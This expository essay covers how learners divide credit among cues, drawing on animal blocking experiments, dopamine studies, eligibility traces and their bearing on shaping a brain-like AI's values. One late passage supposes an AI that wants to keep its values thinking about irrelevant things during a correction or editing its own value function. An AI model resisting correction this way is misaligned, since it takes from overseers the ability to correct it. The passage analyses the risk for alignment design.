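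Credit can be divided much more unevenly if each concept acts on the prediction through two weights in a row, so that its value is their product. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a concept that already has more value gains faster. Suppose the learning rates are still 0.3 and 0.1, both concepts start at a value of 0.01 with their two weights equal, and the steps are very small. "Smile" then ends with about 0.95 and "happiness" with about 0.05. The two-layer network was trained on the same events as the simple one and fits them equally well.

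A nonlinear network can also value a combination of concepts without valuing either one alone. In a linear value function, the score of a happy smile is the sum of the scores for the smile and the happiness, so withholding reward on forced smiles has to move the value to "happiness". A nonlinear network can instead learn to value a smile and happiness only when they occur together. That fits a reward given for happy smiles and withheld for forced ones, but it gives no value to a happy person who isn't smiling.

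Animals can learn that two signals each bring food but that both together don't. To allow for such combinations, Wagner and Rescorla assumed that a pair of signals creates an extra cue of its own, as Pearce and Bouton recount. If the example includes a third concept, "happy smile", that starts at zero like the others and has the same learning rate as "happiness", unrewarded forced smiles eventually bring "smile" to zero and leave "happiness" and "happy smile" at 0.5 each. The learner then values a happy person who isn't smiling at half the proper amount. To correct this, the training has to reward the learner for such people too.

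### Concepts that overlap

The examples so far have treated each concept as a separate switch. In a brain or a neural network, a concept is more likely to be a pattern of activity across many units, and related concepts share some of those units, so credit spreads between them. Suppose the patterns for "smile" and "happiness" are equally strong and overlap by 0.4 (0 means nothing in common, 1 means identical), and every unit has the same learning rate. Full training on "smile" alone then gives "happiness" a value of 0.4 before it has ever been active at a reward. When happy smiles are rewarded afterwards, the learner at first predicts 1.4. Correcting that prediction to the actual reward of 1 leaves "smile" at 0.8 and "happiness" at 0.2, whereas with separate switches "happiness" would have stayed at 0.

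John Pearce proposed that animals attach value to the whole pattern present at the reward. A new pattern gets value only to the extent that it resembles an old one. He measured similarity by squaring the number of features the two patterns share and dividing by the product of their total feature counts. If a happy smile and a forced smile each have ten features and share eight, their similarity is 64/100, so a learner that values happy smiles at 1 would value its first forced smile at 0.64.

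In this theory, withholding the reward on forced smiles instead gives the forced smile a negative value of its own, which cancels the value that generalizes to it from the happy smile. Happiness gains no value as a separate concept, because the learner never divided the scene into concepts. How it would value a quiet, contented person depends on how much that scene looks like the ones it has seen.

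Pearce and Bouton found evidence for both views. Pigeons had more trouble telling apart combinations that shared more elements, as Pearce's theory predicts, but tests with new combinations of familiar signals gave conflicting results. They thought it was too early to say whether animals learn about whole patterns always or only in some circumstances.

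## Experiments on competition between cues in animals

Psychologists found most of these effects in animals before anyone had an equation for them. In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), Ivan Pavlov described training a dog with a touch on the skin and a cold stimulus at the same time. Afterwards the touch alone made the dog salivate but the cold alone did almost nothing, although dogs can learn to salivate to cold when it is the only signal. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*. It is one kind of *cue competition*, in which an animal learns less about a cue when other cues accompany it. In the worked example, "happiness" partly overshadowed "smile".

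George Reynolds showed in 1961 that two animals can learn to respond to different cues from the same training. He gave two pigeons food for pecking a key that showed a white triangle on a red background, and no food when the key showed a white circle on green. Both birds learned to peck at the first display and leave the second alone. Reynolds then showed them the parts separately. One pigeon pecked at plain red and hardly at all at the triangle, and the other pecked at the triangle and mostly ignored red.

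Red and the triangle always appeared together in training, as smiles and happiness did in the example, so the food gave the birds no reason to prefer either. Two pigeons is a tiny sample, but because they differed, the rewards alone can't have determined which cue each bird came to prefer. The experiment doesn't show why they differed. They may have had different built-in preferences, or one may have looked at a different part of the key on the first few trials.

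### Blocking and relative validity

In experiments published in 1968 and 1969, Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue before adding another. The rats pressed a lever for food while he turned signals on and off. A frightened rat stops pressing, so he measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing completely.

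In the first stage, the experimental rats heard a noise and then got a shock to the feet. In the second stage, a noise and a light came on together before each shock. The control rats skipped the first stage, so both groups had the same number of shocks after the light. When Kamin then turned on the light alone, the control rats had a ratio of about 0.05 and the experimental rats about 0.45. Earlier training with the noise had almost completely *blocked* learning about the light.

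If pairing the light with a shock were enough for learning, both groups would have feared the light equally. Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. In a further experiment, he made the shock stronger when he added the light, and the rats did learn to fear the light, an effect psychologists call *unblocking*.

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes a flaw in Kamin's control group. By the time of the test, the experimental rats had received more shocks than the control rats, so they may have reacted less to the light partly because they were used to being shocked. A better design gives the control rats as many shocks in the first stage, but after a different signal.

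Another common design compares a new cue presented with a previously rewarded cue to a new cue presented with a previously unrewarded one. The result is also ambiguous, because an animal may have learned to ignore the unrewarded cue and so learn unusually well about the new cue presented with it. The difference in learning between the two new cues would then be larger than blocking alone would produce.

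In 1968, Allan Wagner and three colleagues tested competition without training any cue beforehand. They presented a light to rats and rabbits, always together with one of two tones. The outcome, which was food in one experiment and a shock in others, followed the light half the time in every group. For some animals, it always came when the light accompanied the first tone and never when it accompanied the second. For the others, it came half the time with either tone. The animals responded much less to the light when the tones predicted the outcome better, which is called the *relative validity* effect. How often a cue has preceded a reward is therefore a poor guide to the cue's value unless you also know which other cues were present.

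The Rescorla–Wagner rule needs an extra assumption to produce Wagner's result, because sharing one error among the cues isn't enough. Suppose the outcome is worth 1, all three cues have the same learning rate, and a missing outcome changes values as readily as a delivered one. After long training, the light then has a value of ⅓ in both groups. If a missing outcome changes values half as readily, the light still ends at ⅓ where the tones are informative but rises to about 0.44 where they aren't.

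### Surprise, attention or retrieval

The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains blocking by the lack of a prediction error. Two later theories explain it by a change in the animal's attention. Nicholas Mackintosh (1975) proposed that animals learn to ignore a cue that predicts an outcome less well than the other cues present. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall (1980) proposed that animals stop attending to a cue once its consequences no longer surprise them. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this loss of attention would correspond to a lower learning rate for the light.

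The first trial on which the noise and light appear together can help distinguish these explanations. If a small error causes blocking, blocking should begin on that trial. If attention causes it, the rat needs at least one trial to discover that the light is useless, so it should learn something about the light on that trial. Some experiments have found blocking on the first trial, and others have not.

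Another test is to give a rat a smaller outcome than it expects. Suppose a rat has learned that a signal brings two shocks, and the experimenter adds a light and drops one of the shocks. The prediction error is negative, so by the Rescorla–Wagner rule the light should become a sign of safety. Anthony Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh reported in 1976 that omitting an expected second shock instead made rats fear the added light more than ordinary blocked rats did. This result fits the idea that any surprise, good or bad, keeps an animal attentive, but the original rule can't explain it.

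Alternatively, the rat may learn about the light perfectly well but fail to use what it learned. *Blocking as a retrieval failure* (1982) reports experiments with thirsty rats that paused their licking when afraid. After blocking the light with a tone in the usual way, the experimenters gave the rats one of three reminders before the test: a shock, the light alone, or time in the apparatus. Each reminder made the rats more afraid of the light. This is very hard to explain if they had learned nothing about it, particularly in the case of the light alone, since showing a light without a shock would normally reduce fear.

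Control rats that had the same training and reminders but never saw the light with the tone didn't show comparable fear. In other control rats, which had no earlier training with the tone, reminders tended to weaken fear of the light, so the reminders weren't simply making every rat more nervous. The paper's conclusion is that a failure of retrieval at least partly explains blocking.

Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel turned this idea into a theory, the comparator hypothesis, in 1988. They proposed that at the test the light reminds the rat of the noise, and that the rat responds weakly to the light because the noise was the better predictor. If so, repeatedly presenting the noise without a shock after training should bring back fear of the light. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this fear should not return, because the light is absent while the noise loses its value. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller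 found such a recovery in 1999. Holland looked for it the same year, after both blocking and overshadowing, and found none.

The disagreement matters for what a learner values, because a concept with hidden value could start to influence behavior without another reward, whereas a concept that never gained value would need another reward to gain some. A simple linear value function cannot contain hidden values, but a brain might, as might an artificial system that stores memories of past episodes and compares them.

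### Restoring the error signal in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested the surprise explanation more directly by studying midbrain neurons that release dopamine. These neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and much less when it expects the reward, so their firing resembles a prediction error. In a 2001 blocking experiment, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz found that monkeys learned about an added cue only when the reward after it produced a strong dopamine response, but this correlation doesn't show that the dopamine response caused the learning.

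Steinberg and colleagues (2013) changed the dopamine signal directly, using *optogenetics*, a method that makes chosen neurons fire when light shines on them. Aggarwal (2019) describes the design in *The Role of Ventral Tegmental Area and Nucleus Accumbens*. Rats first learned that one cue preceded sugar water, then received the same sugar water after that cue and a second one were presented together. In one group, the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons as each of these expected rewards arrived. When the second cue later appeared alone, those rats responded to it more than unstimulated rats did. Rats stimulated between trials instead showed no such increase, so the timing of the extra dopamine mattered.

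The stimulated rats still received a reward they already expected, and the second cue added no information about it. But the stimulation changed the error signal in their brains, and the cue gained credit. This is strong evidence that the error signal helps to determine credit during learning. It would be hard to explain blocking entirely as a failure to show at the test what was learned.

Aggarwal points out that the stimulation released more dopamine than a natural surprise does, so it may have interfered with blocking in some other way. He instead tried to stop the brain from suppressing its normal response to an expected reward. Blocking weakened when a drug prevented inhibition in the dopamine neurons' region while rats were learning about the paired cues. It also weakened when he silenced the nucleus accumbens, an area that helps control those neurons, either at that stage or during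 the earlier training with one cue. These results don't depend on an artificially large burst of dopamine, although silencing a whole brain area can have other effects.

### Rats that value the lever and rats that don't

The rats in these experiments didn't all respond to the same cue in the same way. In a common procedure, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and then food drops into a cup, whatever the rat does. Iliescu (2019) describes some rats, called *sign-trackers*, that go to the lever and interact with it, and others, called *goal-trackers*, that go to the cup where the food will arrive.

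Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever means food. But Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel found in 2009 that sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers to poke their noses into a hole when the only result was a brief appearance of the lever. The lever had become rewarding in itself, much more so for the sign-trackers. In Byrnes's terms, both kinds of rat had a world model that connected the lever with food, but the sign-trackers' value functions assigned the lever a higher value.

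This goes further than Reynolds's result, because his pigeons might simply have noticed different features of the key, whereas a goal-tracker notices the lever and uses it to predict food but doesn't seem to value it much. However, the division into two groups depends partly on where researchers draw the line, and many rats do some of both. Holland, Asem and colleagues (2013), in *Blocking in autoshaped lever-pressing procedures with rats*, classed only 3 of their 68 rats as goal-trackers. In their first experiment, most of the others went to the food cup early in training and did so less as they began to press the lever more.

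Sign-trackers and goal-trackers may also differ in whether they show blocking. Aggarwal sorted the rats from his earlier experiments by their response to the first cue and found blocking in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers. He had reason to expect this because Flagel and colleagues had found in 2011 that the dopamine response to an expected reward shrinks in sign-trackers but stays large in goal-trackers. A goal-tracker would therefore still have an error signal for learning about a second cue.

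Blocking also depended on which cue was trained first. Holland and colleagues trained rats with one lever that preceded food and another that didn't, then presented a noise together with one of the levers, followed by food. Rats that heard the noise with the food lever later showed no reliable response to it. Rats that heard it with the other lever did respond, at least for the first four test trials. But in another experiment, where a sound was trained first, it didn't block learning about a lever.

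Holland and colleagues found that training with one lever didn't block learning about another lever either. This counts against one possible explanation for why a sound doesn't block a lever, which is that rats connect a lever with the pleasure of eating and a sound with something more general. They suggested that a lever might gain value mostly by appearing just before food, while a sound gains value only if the food is surprising. This would mean that the same animal divides credit by different rules for different cues, but it is still speculation. The noise experiment is also only modest evidence for complete blocking, since it had 14 rats after exclusions and neither group responded to the noise in the second test.

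### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Tom Beckers had helped to produce successful blocking experiments when he and his colleagues set out to build a reliable procedure for studying blocking in the brain. Maes and colleagues report 15 experiments from that effort, run at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of California, Los Angeles. In each, the control animals first learned about a different cue than the blocking group did, which is the better control, and then both groups learned about the same pair of cues.

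| Experiments | Animals | Outcome | Number in each experiment | The two paired cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mice | Shock | 20–24 | A light and a sound |
| 5–6 | Rats | Shock | 24 | Two sounds |
| 7–10 | Rats | Shock | 8 | Two sounds |
| 11–14 | Rats | Food | 12–24 | Two sounds |
| 15 | Rats | Food | 60 | A light and a sound |

None of the experiments found a statistically significant blocking effect. Their combined results were nearly eight times as likely if blocking did not occur in these experiments as if it did, given the researchers' assumptions about how large the effect might be. For the last experiment, the researchers publicly registered their plan, then copied a published experiment that had found blocking as exactly as possible. This replication had more than a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

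In that experiment, the rats in both groups hardly responded to the added light. They could evidently see it, because they learned about it when Maes and colleagues then trained them with the light alone. The sound had probably overshadowed the light equally in both groups, whether or not the rats already knew that the sound meant food.

Maes and colleagues accept that blocking exists. When they added the 11 blocking effects from their own earlier work to the analysis, the odds favoring blocking over no effect rose to more than 100 to 1. They concluded that blocking depends heavily on conditions nobody has properly identified, and that textbooks make it look more reliable than it is. Weak control groups may have exaggerated some published effects, and researchers who failed to find blocking may have assumed they had made a mistake and left the result unpublished.

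Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that newer models predict most of the failures. In these models, an animal can treat two cues as one whole pattern, and it generally does so more when the cues are similar, such as two sounds. Blocking is then weaker, either because what the animal learned about the first sound carries over less well to the pair, or because it treats both sounds and the pair as the same thing. Ten of the 15 experiments paired one sound with another.

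Soto set aside three more experiments because the control animals barely responded to the added cue, so the blocked animals couldn't respond much less. That left two experiments with mice, in which a light had to block a tone that may have been much more noticeable. Sanderson and colleagues had also found in 2016 that a light blocked a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after the mice had learned what it meant.

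In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) replied that other researchers had often found blocking with two sounds. The models could account for a complete absence of blocking only if the animals treated the cues as a pattern to an extreme degree, and the models gave no way to predict when this would happen. Two of the three models Soto used also predicted that the animals would respond weakly to the added cue in both groups, but the rats in the ten experiments with two sounds responded strongly.

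Maes and colleagues also argued that bad luck was an unlikely explanation. Each of those ten experiments had an estimated chance of at least 70% of detecting an effect of the published size, so the chance of missing it all ten times would be at most 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But this estimate relies on published effect sizes, and they suspect that the published record is biased. If true blocking effects are usually smaller than published ones, ten misses would be much less surprising.

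Soto probably has part of the explanation, but he acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested his prediction by directly comparing blocking with similar and dissimilar cues. An experiment that varied only the cues' similarity, using the same kind of rat and a good control group, would do more to settle the dispute than another simulation.

Control over when trials start can also affect competition between cues. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, ran trials close together, which usually weakens competition. One group of eight rats started each trial by poking their noses into a hole. Each rat in a second group of eight received the same cues and sugar at the same times as a rat in the first group, but had no control over them. Only the rats that started their own trials showed blocking. The experiment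 compared cues added to a rewarded cue with cues added to an unrewarded one, so it has the ambiguity described earlier.

Their second experiment gives better evidence. Sugar followed one sound 75% of the time and another sound 25% of the time. A light that always meant sugar came with the first sound whenever sugar followed, and a different light that never meant sugar came with the second sound whenever no sugar followed. A rat that only counted pairings would respond more to the first sound. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite. After long training, if arriving and missing rewards count equally, it gives the first sound a value of 0 and the second about 0.57. The rats that started their own trials came to respond more to the second sound, but the passive rats didn't.

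*Behavioral determinants in the expression of the Kamin blocking effect* (Aggarwal and Wickens, 2021) reviews the many conditions that blocking depends on and what they imply for theories of learning. Despite these conditions and the fifteen failures to find blocking, even a few sound demonstrations show that being present at a reward isn't always enough for a cue to gain full credit. Soto is right that overshadowing, relative validity and unblocking support the same conclusion.

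The failed blocking experiments make predictions about a particular learner less reliable. They are not evidence against the earlier calculation of blocking in an artificial value function that learns only from a shared error. But that calculation may be wrong for a learner that also shifts its attention, treats cues as patterns or retrieves old memories. For example, a designer might train a brain-like AI to value happiness first, hoping that smiles will then gain no value of their own. That plan relies on blocking, which experienced researchers using a careful design failed 15 times to produce in rats and mice.

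## How the timing of reward decides what gets valued

Cue competition divides credit among concepts that are active together. But thoughts also follow one another, and a reward or a pain can arrive partway through the sequence. Byrnes's first approximation credits the thought that is active "right now". His *Social drives 1* (2025) instead defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward, so the two versions can credit different thoughts.

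Byrnes gives the example of walking down the street, thinking about last night's television show, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention turns to the pain and its cause at almost the same time as his brain updates the values of the active concepts. If the update came first, he would expect back pain whenever he thought about the show, so his attention has to move before the update. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly manages this, although the show might pick up a slight bad association.

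*Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (updated May 2026) suggests how the brainstem could arrange the right order. When an innate detector responds to a spider at the edge of someone's vision, it also triggers a reflex that turns their eyes, head and attention towards the spider. During a daydream, the visual areas a person is aware of can run almost independently of the eyes. Involuntary attention forces those areas to match what the eyes see, so the spider becomes a central part of the thought.

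Innate circuits may also switch learning off when it would teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a predictor learns which concepts go with a person's own anger. Someone reading about a furious character has the concept of rage active but may feel little or no anger. Learning from that moment would weaken the correct association between the concept and the feeling. Byrnes proposes that the predictor's learning rate falls to zero unless the person is attending to their own bodily feelings. He doesn't know which brain signals would control this.

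### Credit for earlier thoughts

Even if attention moves in time, the concept that deserves the credit may no longer be active. Engineers usually handle this with *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the final reward. They often add an *eligibility trace*, a temporary mark on recently active concepts that lets a later reward change them:

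δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Δw = αδₜeₜ

- t counts the steps, with one thought per step.
- xₜ is 1 for each concept active at step t and 0 for every other concept.
- eₜ is the trace. At every step, each concept's trace shrinks by the factor γλ and then rises by 1 if the concept is active.
- γ is the discount factor from the textbook definition of value. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the trace fades, and has nothing to do with the λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.
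- rₜ is the reward at step t, Vₜ is the value of the current thought, and Vₜ₊₁ is the value of the next one.
- δₜ is the prediction error.
- w holds the values of all the concepts, Δw is the change in those values, and α is the learning rate.

If λ is 0 and nothing of value follows, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule again.

Suppose an AI has three thoughts in a row: "I am telling a joke", "she is happy" and "she is smiling". All values start at zero, γλ is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the reward is 1. If the reward arrives during the third thought, the traces are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them by α gives gains in value of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. If the reward arrives later, the AI has moved on to other thoughts, which have their own traces.

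| When the reward arrives | Gain for "joke" | Gain for "happy" | Gain for "smiling" | Gain for all later thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During "smiling" | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One step later | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Three steps later | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.0125 | 0.175 |

"Smiling" gains twice as much as "happy" in every row. Both traces fade at the same rate, so delaying the reward shrinks both gains without moving credit from the later thought to the earlier one. Most of the credit then goes to whatever the AI thought about after those two thoughts.

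With repetition, "happy" gains more value, because once "smiling" has some value, the step from "happy" to "smiling" produces a positive prediction error before any reward arrives. If the same thoughts always come in the same order, the reward always arrives with "smiling", and γ is 0.9, the values settle at 1 for "smiling", 0.9 for "happy" and 0.81 for "joke". Changing λ affects only how quickly they settle.

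The trace therefore matters most for events that happen only a few times. It also matters when the thoughts between the cause and the reward differ each time, because then none of them gains a steady value that could be passed back to the earlier thought.

### How long the brain keeps a trace

In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues looked for such a trace in the dendritic spines of neurons in the nucleus accumbens. These spines are tiny bumps where a neuron receives signals from others. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) describes the procedure. The researchers released a chemical messenger onto a spine to imitate an incoming signal, then made the neuron fire three times right after. They did this ten times in about a second, then stimulated dopamine fibers for about 0.3 seconds after various delays. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which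 indicates the strength of the connection.

Dopamine enlarged the spines only if it came within a few seconds of the paired activity, as recounted in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020). Yagishita and colleagues measured the delay from the start of the one-second pairing, while the 2018 review measures it from the end, so a delay of one second in the original paper is zero in the review.

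Byrnes estimates that attention shifts about ten times a second. A window of two or three seconds would then hold 20 or 30 thoughts, including, in the punch example, the thought of the television show. Turning to the punch gives the right thought a fresh trace but doesn't erase the older trace left by the show. This could explain the slight bad association that Byrnes allows for, which would presumably fade as he thought about the show again without being hit. But applying results from single spines under artificial stimulation to the credit that whole thoughts receive is a large extrapolation.

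Some traces last much longer. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) let rats drink saccharin for the first time and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats injected up to 8 hours after the taste later avoided saccharin, but rats injected 20 hours after it did not. Rats injected an hour before the taste developed no aversion either.

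After a gap of 1 to 3 hours, the aversion lasted until about the seventh test, but after 4 to 8 hours it was gone by the fourth. A weaker injection still produced an aversion after 4 hours but not after 5. Adaikkan and Rosenblum concluded that a new taste leaves a strong trace for about three hours and a weak one for up to eight.

They then looked for the physical basis of the trace in the insular cortex, which represents tastes. The enzyme CaMKII can keep itself switched on after the signal that activated it ends. Its self-activated form was more abundant in the insular cortex from half an hour to three hours after the new taste, and was back to normal at five hours. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the taste weakened the aversion, whether the nausea came at 3 hours or 5. Blocking it at 4 hours did not affect the aversion in rats that became nauseous at 5 hours, so the weak trace depends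 on the enzyme early on but not later.

Adaikkan and Rosenblum argue that CaMKII maintains the strong trace, but one of their results fits this poorly. Blocking the enzyme two hours after the taste made no difference to rats that became nauseous at three hours, although their brains should still have needed the strong trace then. The enzyme may do more to establish the trace than to maintain it.

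A trace that lasts for hours would be nearly useless for ordinary thoughts, since a person who has ten thoughts a second has 36,000 in an hour. It works for learning from poisoning because a rat encounters few new tastes in a day and its brain links nausea to tastes much more readily than to sounds.

### Learning backwards from reward

Temporal-difference learning runs forwards, from a cue to the reward that may follow. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain updates its estimate of how often each cue has come before that reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

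p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse gets sugar in 10 of 1,000 moments, always just after a tone that sounds at no other time. A lamp is on throughout. Both cues precede every reward, so p(cue | reward) is 1 for each. But the tone is as rare as the sugar, so p(reward | tone) is also 1, while p(reward | lamp) is only 0.01. In the ANCCR theory, dopamine signals that an event has a meaningful cause or effect, rather than signaling a prediction error.

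ANCCR makes the unusual prediction that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare. The backward estimate changes only when a reward arrives, but the estimates of how common the cue and the reward are change all the time. The extra learning per reward is needed for all of these estimates to cover the same stretch of the past.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this prediction on thirsty mice. Each mouse heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. Mice that waited 60 seconds between one reward and the next tone needed about 94 pairings before they began to lick in anticipation, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about 9. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about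 a tenth as many pairings in the 600-second group.

The same tenfold difference appeared with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds. The rule did not hold with gaps of an hour. It predicted learning after 1.3 pairings, but the mice took 3.6, which is still few.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps didn't learn faster when they had only six pairings a day, even if they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Extra tones without sugar didn't slow down the mice with long gaps. Two unannounced servings of chocolate milk in each long gap slowed them only slightly, from about 9 pairings to 12. Learning speed therefore seems to depend mostly on the time since the last reward of the same kind.

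The most surprising result came from a group of mice that got sugar after only half the tones. The tones came as often as before, so the rewards were twice as far apart. These mice learned after about 45 rewards, roughly half the usual number.

Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this. The best-fitting version that Burke and colleagues tested needed more total training time as the gaps grew. Making the learning rate proportional to the gap brings the model closer to the data, but Burke and colleagues call this ad hoc because temporal-difference updates happen at every step, not only at rewards. They also found that dopamine began to dip at missing rewards much later in training than it began to rise at the tone. In the usual models the two responses develop together, although a model that learns the timing of a reward separately might explain the lag.

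Qian and colleagues have defended forward learning. They weakened a learned link between a cue and a reward by adding extra rewards, and found that the link weakened more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when they followed a different cue. They argued that learning backwards from rewards couldn't explain the difference. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that an animal may treat two cues as partly the same thing if they come before the same reward, so extra rewards after the second cue would help preserve what it learned about the first. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR, much as the adjusted learning rate does to the forward models.

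A third approach measures how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) compares the rate of reward during the cue with the overall rate in the test chamber. Burke and colleagues object that such theories predict that learning takes the same number of rewards when only half the tones bring sugar as when all of them do.

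This dispute also affects the evidence that dopamine gives cues value. In the earlier experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, extra dopamine made rats respond to a cue despite blocking. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which artificial bursts of dopamine gave the preceding cues no value of their own. The rats instead learned to associate the cues with the events that followed. Steinberg's rats may therefore have learned that the second cue meant sugar without coming to value the cue itself. In Byrnes's terms, the dopamine would then have changed the world model and not the value function.

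If a brain-like AI followed the rule about spacing, one accidental reward after a long gap could teach it a lot, and its designer couldn't strengthen a value just by fitting more rewards into the same hour. An ordinary artificial learner with a fixed learning rate would behave differently. Burke's mice had only one rewarded cue, so the experiments show how fast a cue gains credit but give little evidence about how several cues share it.

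### Steering values by timing

A designer might try to choose what an AI values by delivering reward when the right concept is active. Byrnes has tentatively suggested using timing to limit an AI's desire for its own reward signal. The update would finish before the AI notices the reward, so the concept of being rewarded wouldn't be active and would get no credit. He presumed that preventing the desire altogether would take other techniques, such as finding that concept inside the AI and disconnecting it from the predictors.

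One difficulty is that an AI soon learns to expect its rewards, and then it has the concept of reward in mind before they arrive. Another is that the punch example needs a slower update, one that waits until attention has reached the cause. An update fast enough to leave out the concept of reward may also come too early to include the cause, in which case it would credit the television show.

The designer also has to know what the AI is thinking at that moment. Nobody schedules an AI's thoughts about happiness the way Burke and colleagues scheduled their tone. Asking the AI may not help much. Byrnes points out that people often miss shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second. The cortex can also retrieve its own activity from about half a second earlier, which makes it hard for people to tell exactly when they had a thought.

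The Thought Assessors provide a partial readout of the AI's thoughts. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it covers only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a thought is likely to lead to a sweet taste. A designer who wanted to time rewards for happiness would need a predictor for happiness, and a predictor trained on smiles might respond to smiles. More realistically, the designer could allow updates only while the AI is attending to the person in front of it. This cruder control would keep most of the credit from going to daydreams, but the AI could still credit the smile rather than the happiness.

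The faster an AI thinks, the harder it is to time a reward to the right thought. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button one second after the right thought, and the AI has ten thoughts a second. The thought is then ten steps old, and if γλ is 0.5, its trace has fallen to about 0.001. A higher γλ preserves more of that trace, but also more of the traces of surrounding thoughts. In a long stream of thoughts that are all different, a thought from ten steps back can get at most 3.5% of the credit, whatever the value of γλ. If the AI thinks 100 times faster, the same one-second delay reduces that maximum to about 0.04%.

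Repeated training helps if the right thought comes before every reward while other thoughts vary. But thoughts of the trainer and the button may come before every reward too. Software can deliver a reward much faster than a trainer can, but it can't make people react faster. A person may take a second to get a joke, and by then a fast AI has thought about many other things.

An AI that directs its own thinking could also interfere with credit assignment. Byrnes says that people can influence it indirectly, much as he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. Someone who hates an activity might come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep its current values and expected a correction could think about something irrelevant when the correction arrived. It might even be able to edit its value function directly.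 Byrnes adds that credit assignment continues when people recall an event, so what the AI thinks about later may also matter.

The timing of the reward can't separate concepts that are always active together. If "smile" and "happiness" are active at the same steps, their traces are always equal, so the reward credits both equally whenever it fires. Learning backwards can't separate them either, because both concepts are equally common and come before the reward equally often.

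A reader objected that if a spider appears in a dark corner, Byrnes's account predicts fear of everything active at the time, including the corner, anyone standing nearby and the fabric of one's clothes. Byrnes replied that fewer concepts are active at once than that, because attention moves quickly and the spider draws most of it. The reader then imagined a spider landing on an old exercise bike in a basement. Someone would be paying attention to the bike too, but probably wouldn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that some of the fear would attach to the bike. He thinks the brain learns that the bike, the basement and the lighting are each weak evidence of danger. Another bike in another room would cause too little fear to notice, but after spiders on five bikes in five places, the fear of bikes would be obvious.

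Timing can help separate two concepts if one stays active longer than the other. Suppose the AI notices a smile and the person's happiness at the same step, then stops thinking about the smile but keeps thinking about the happiness. If the reward comes three steps later and γλ is 0.5, the trace for "smile" is down to 0.125 and the trace for "happiness" is up to 1.875. With equal learning rates, "happiness" gains 15 times as much as "smile". The delay helps because it creates a separating case, in which the AI is thinking about happiness without the smile. If the AI had kept thinking about the smile instead, the same delay would have favored the smile by 15 to 1.

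## Why some concepts are easier to value than others

When two concepts are active at the same moments and predict a reward equally well, the learner's built-in biases determine how credit is divided between them. The crudest of these biases is wiring, because a predictor can give credit only to its own inputs. One that receives only taste signals can never learn that a bell means food. Byrnes calls this a *prior*, an assumption the learner has before it sees any evidence. In his example, a predictor with input only from the visual cortex in effect starts with 100% certainty that only visual patterns could matter.

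### Bright, noisy water

John Garcia found the best-known case by accident while studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. The rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the flavor of the water made the difference. When he added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank far less.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), rats licked saccharin-flavored water from a spout, and their licking also set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill from radiation or a lithium injection, while others got a shock to the feet. After several rounds, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had become ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

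The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this reversal. It gives each cue a single learning rate α, whatever the outcome, so a cue that gains more associative strength than another when paired with shock must also gain more when paired with illness. To fit the rat data, the rule would need a separate learning rate for each combination of cue and outcome.

Garcia (1981) recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers thought it had too many treatments, and others thought it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

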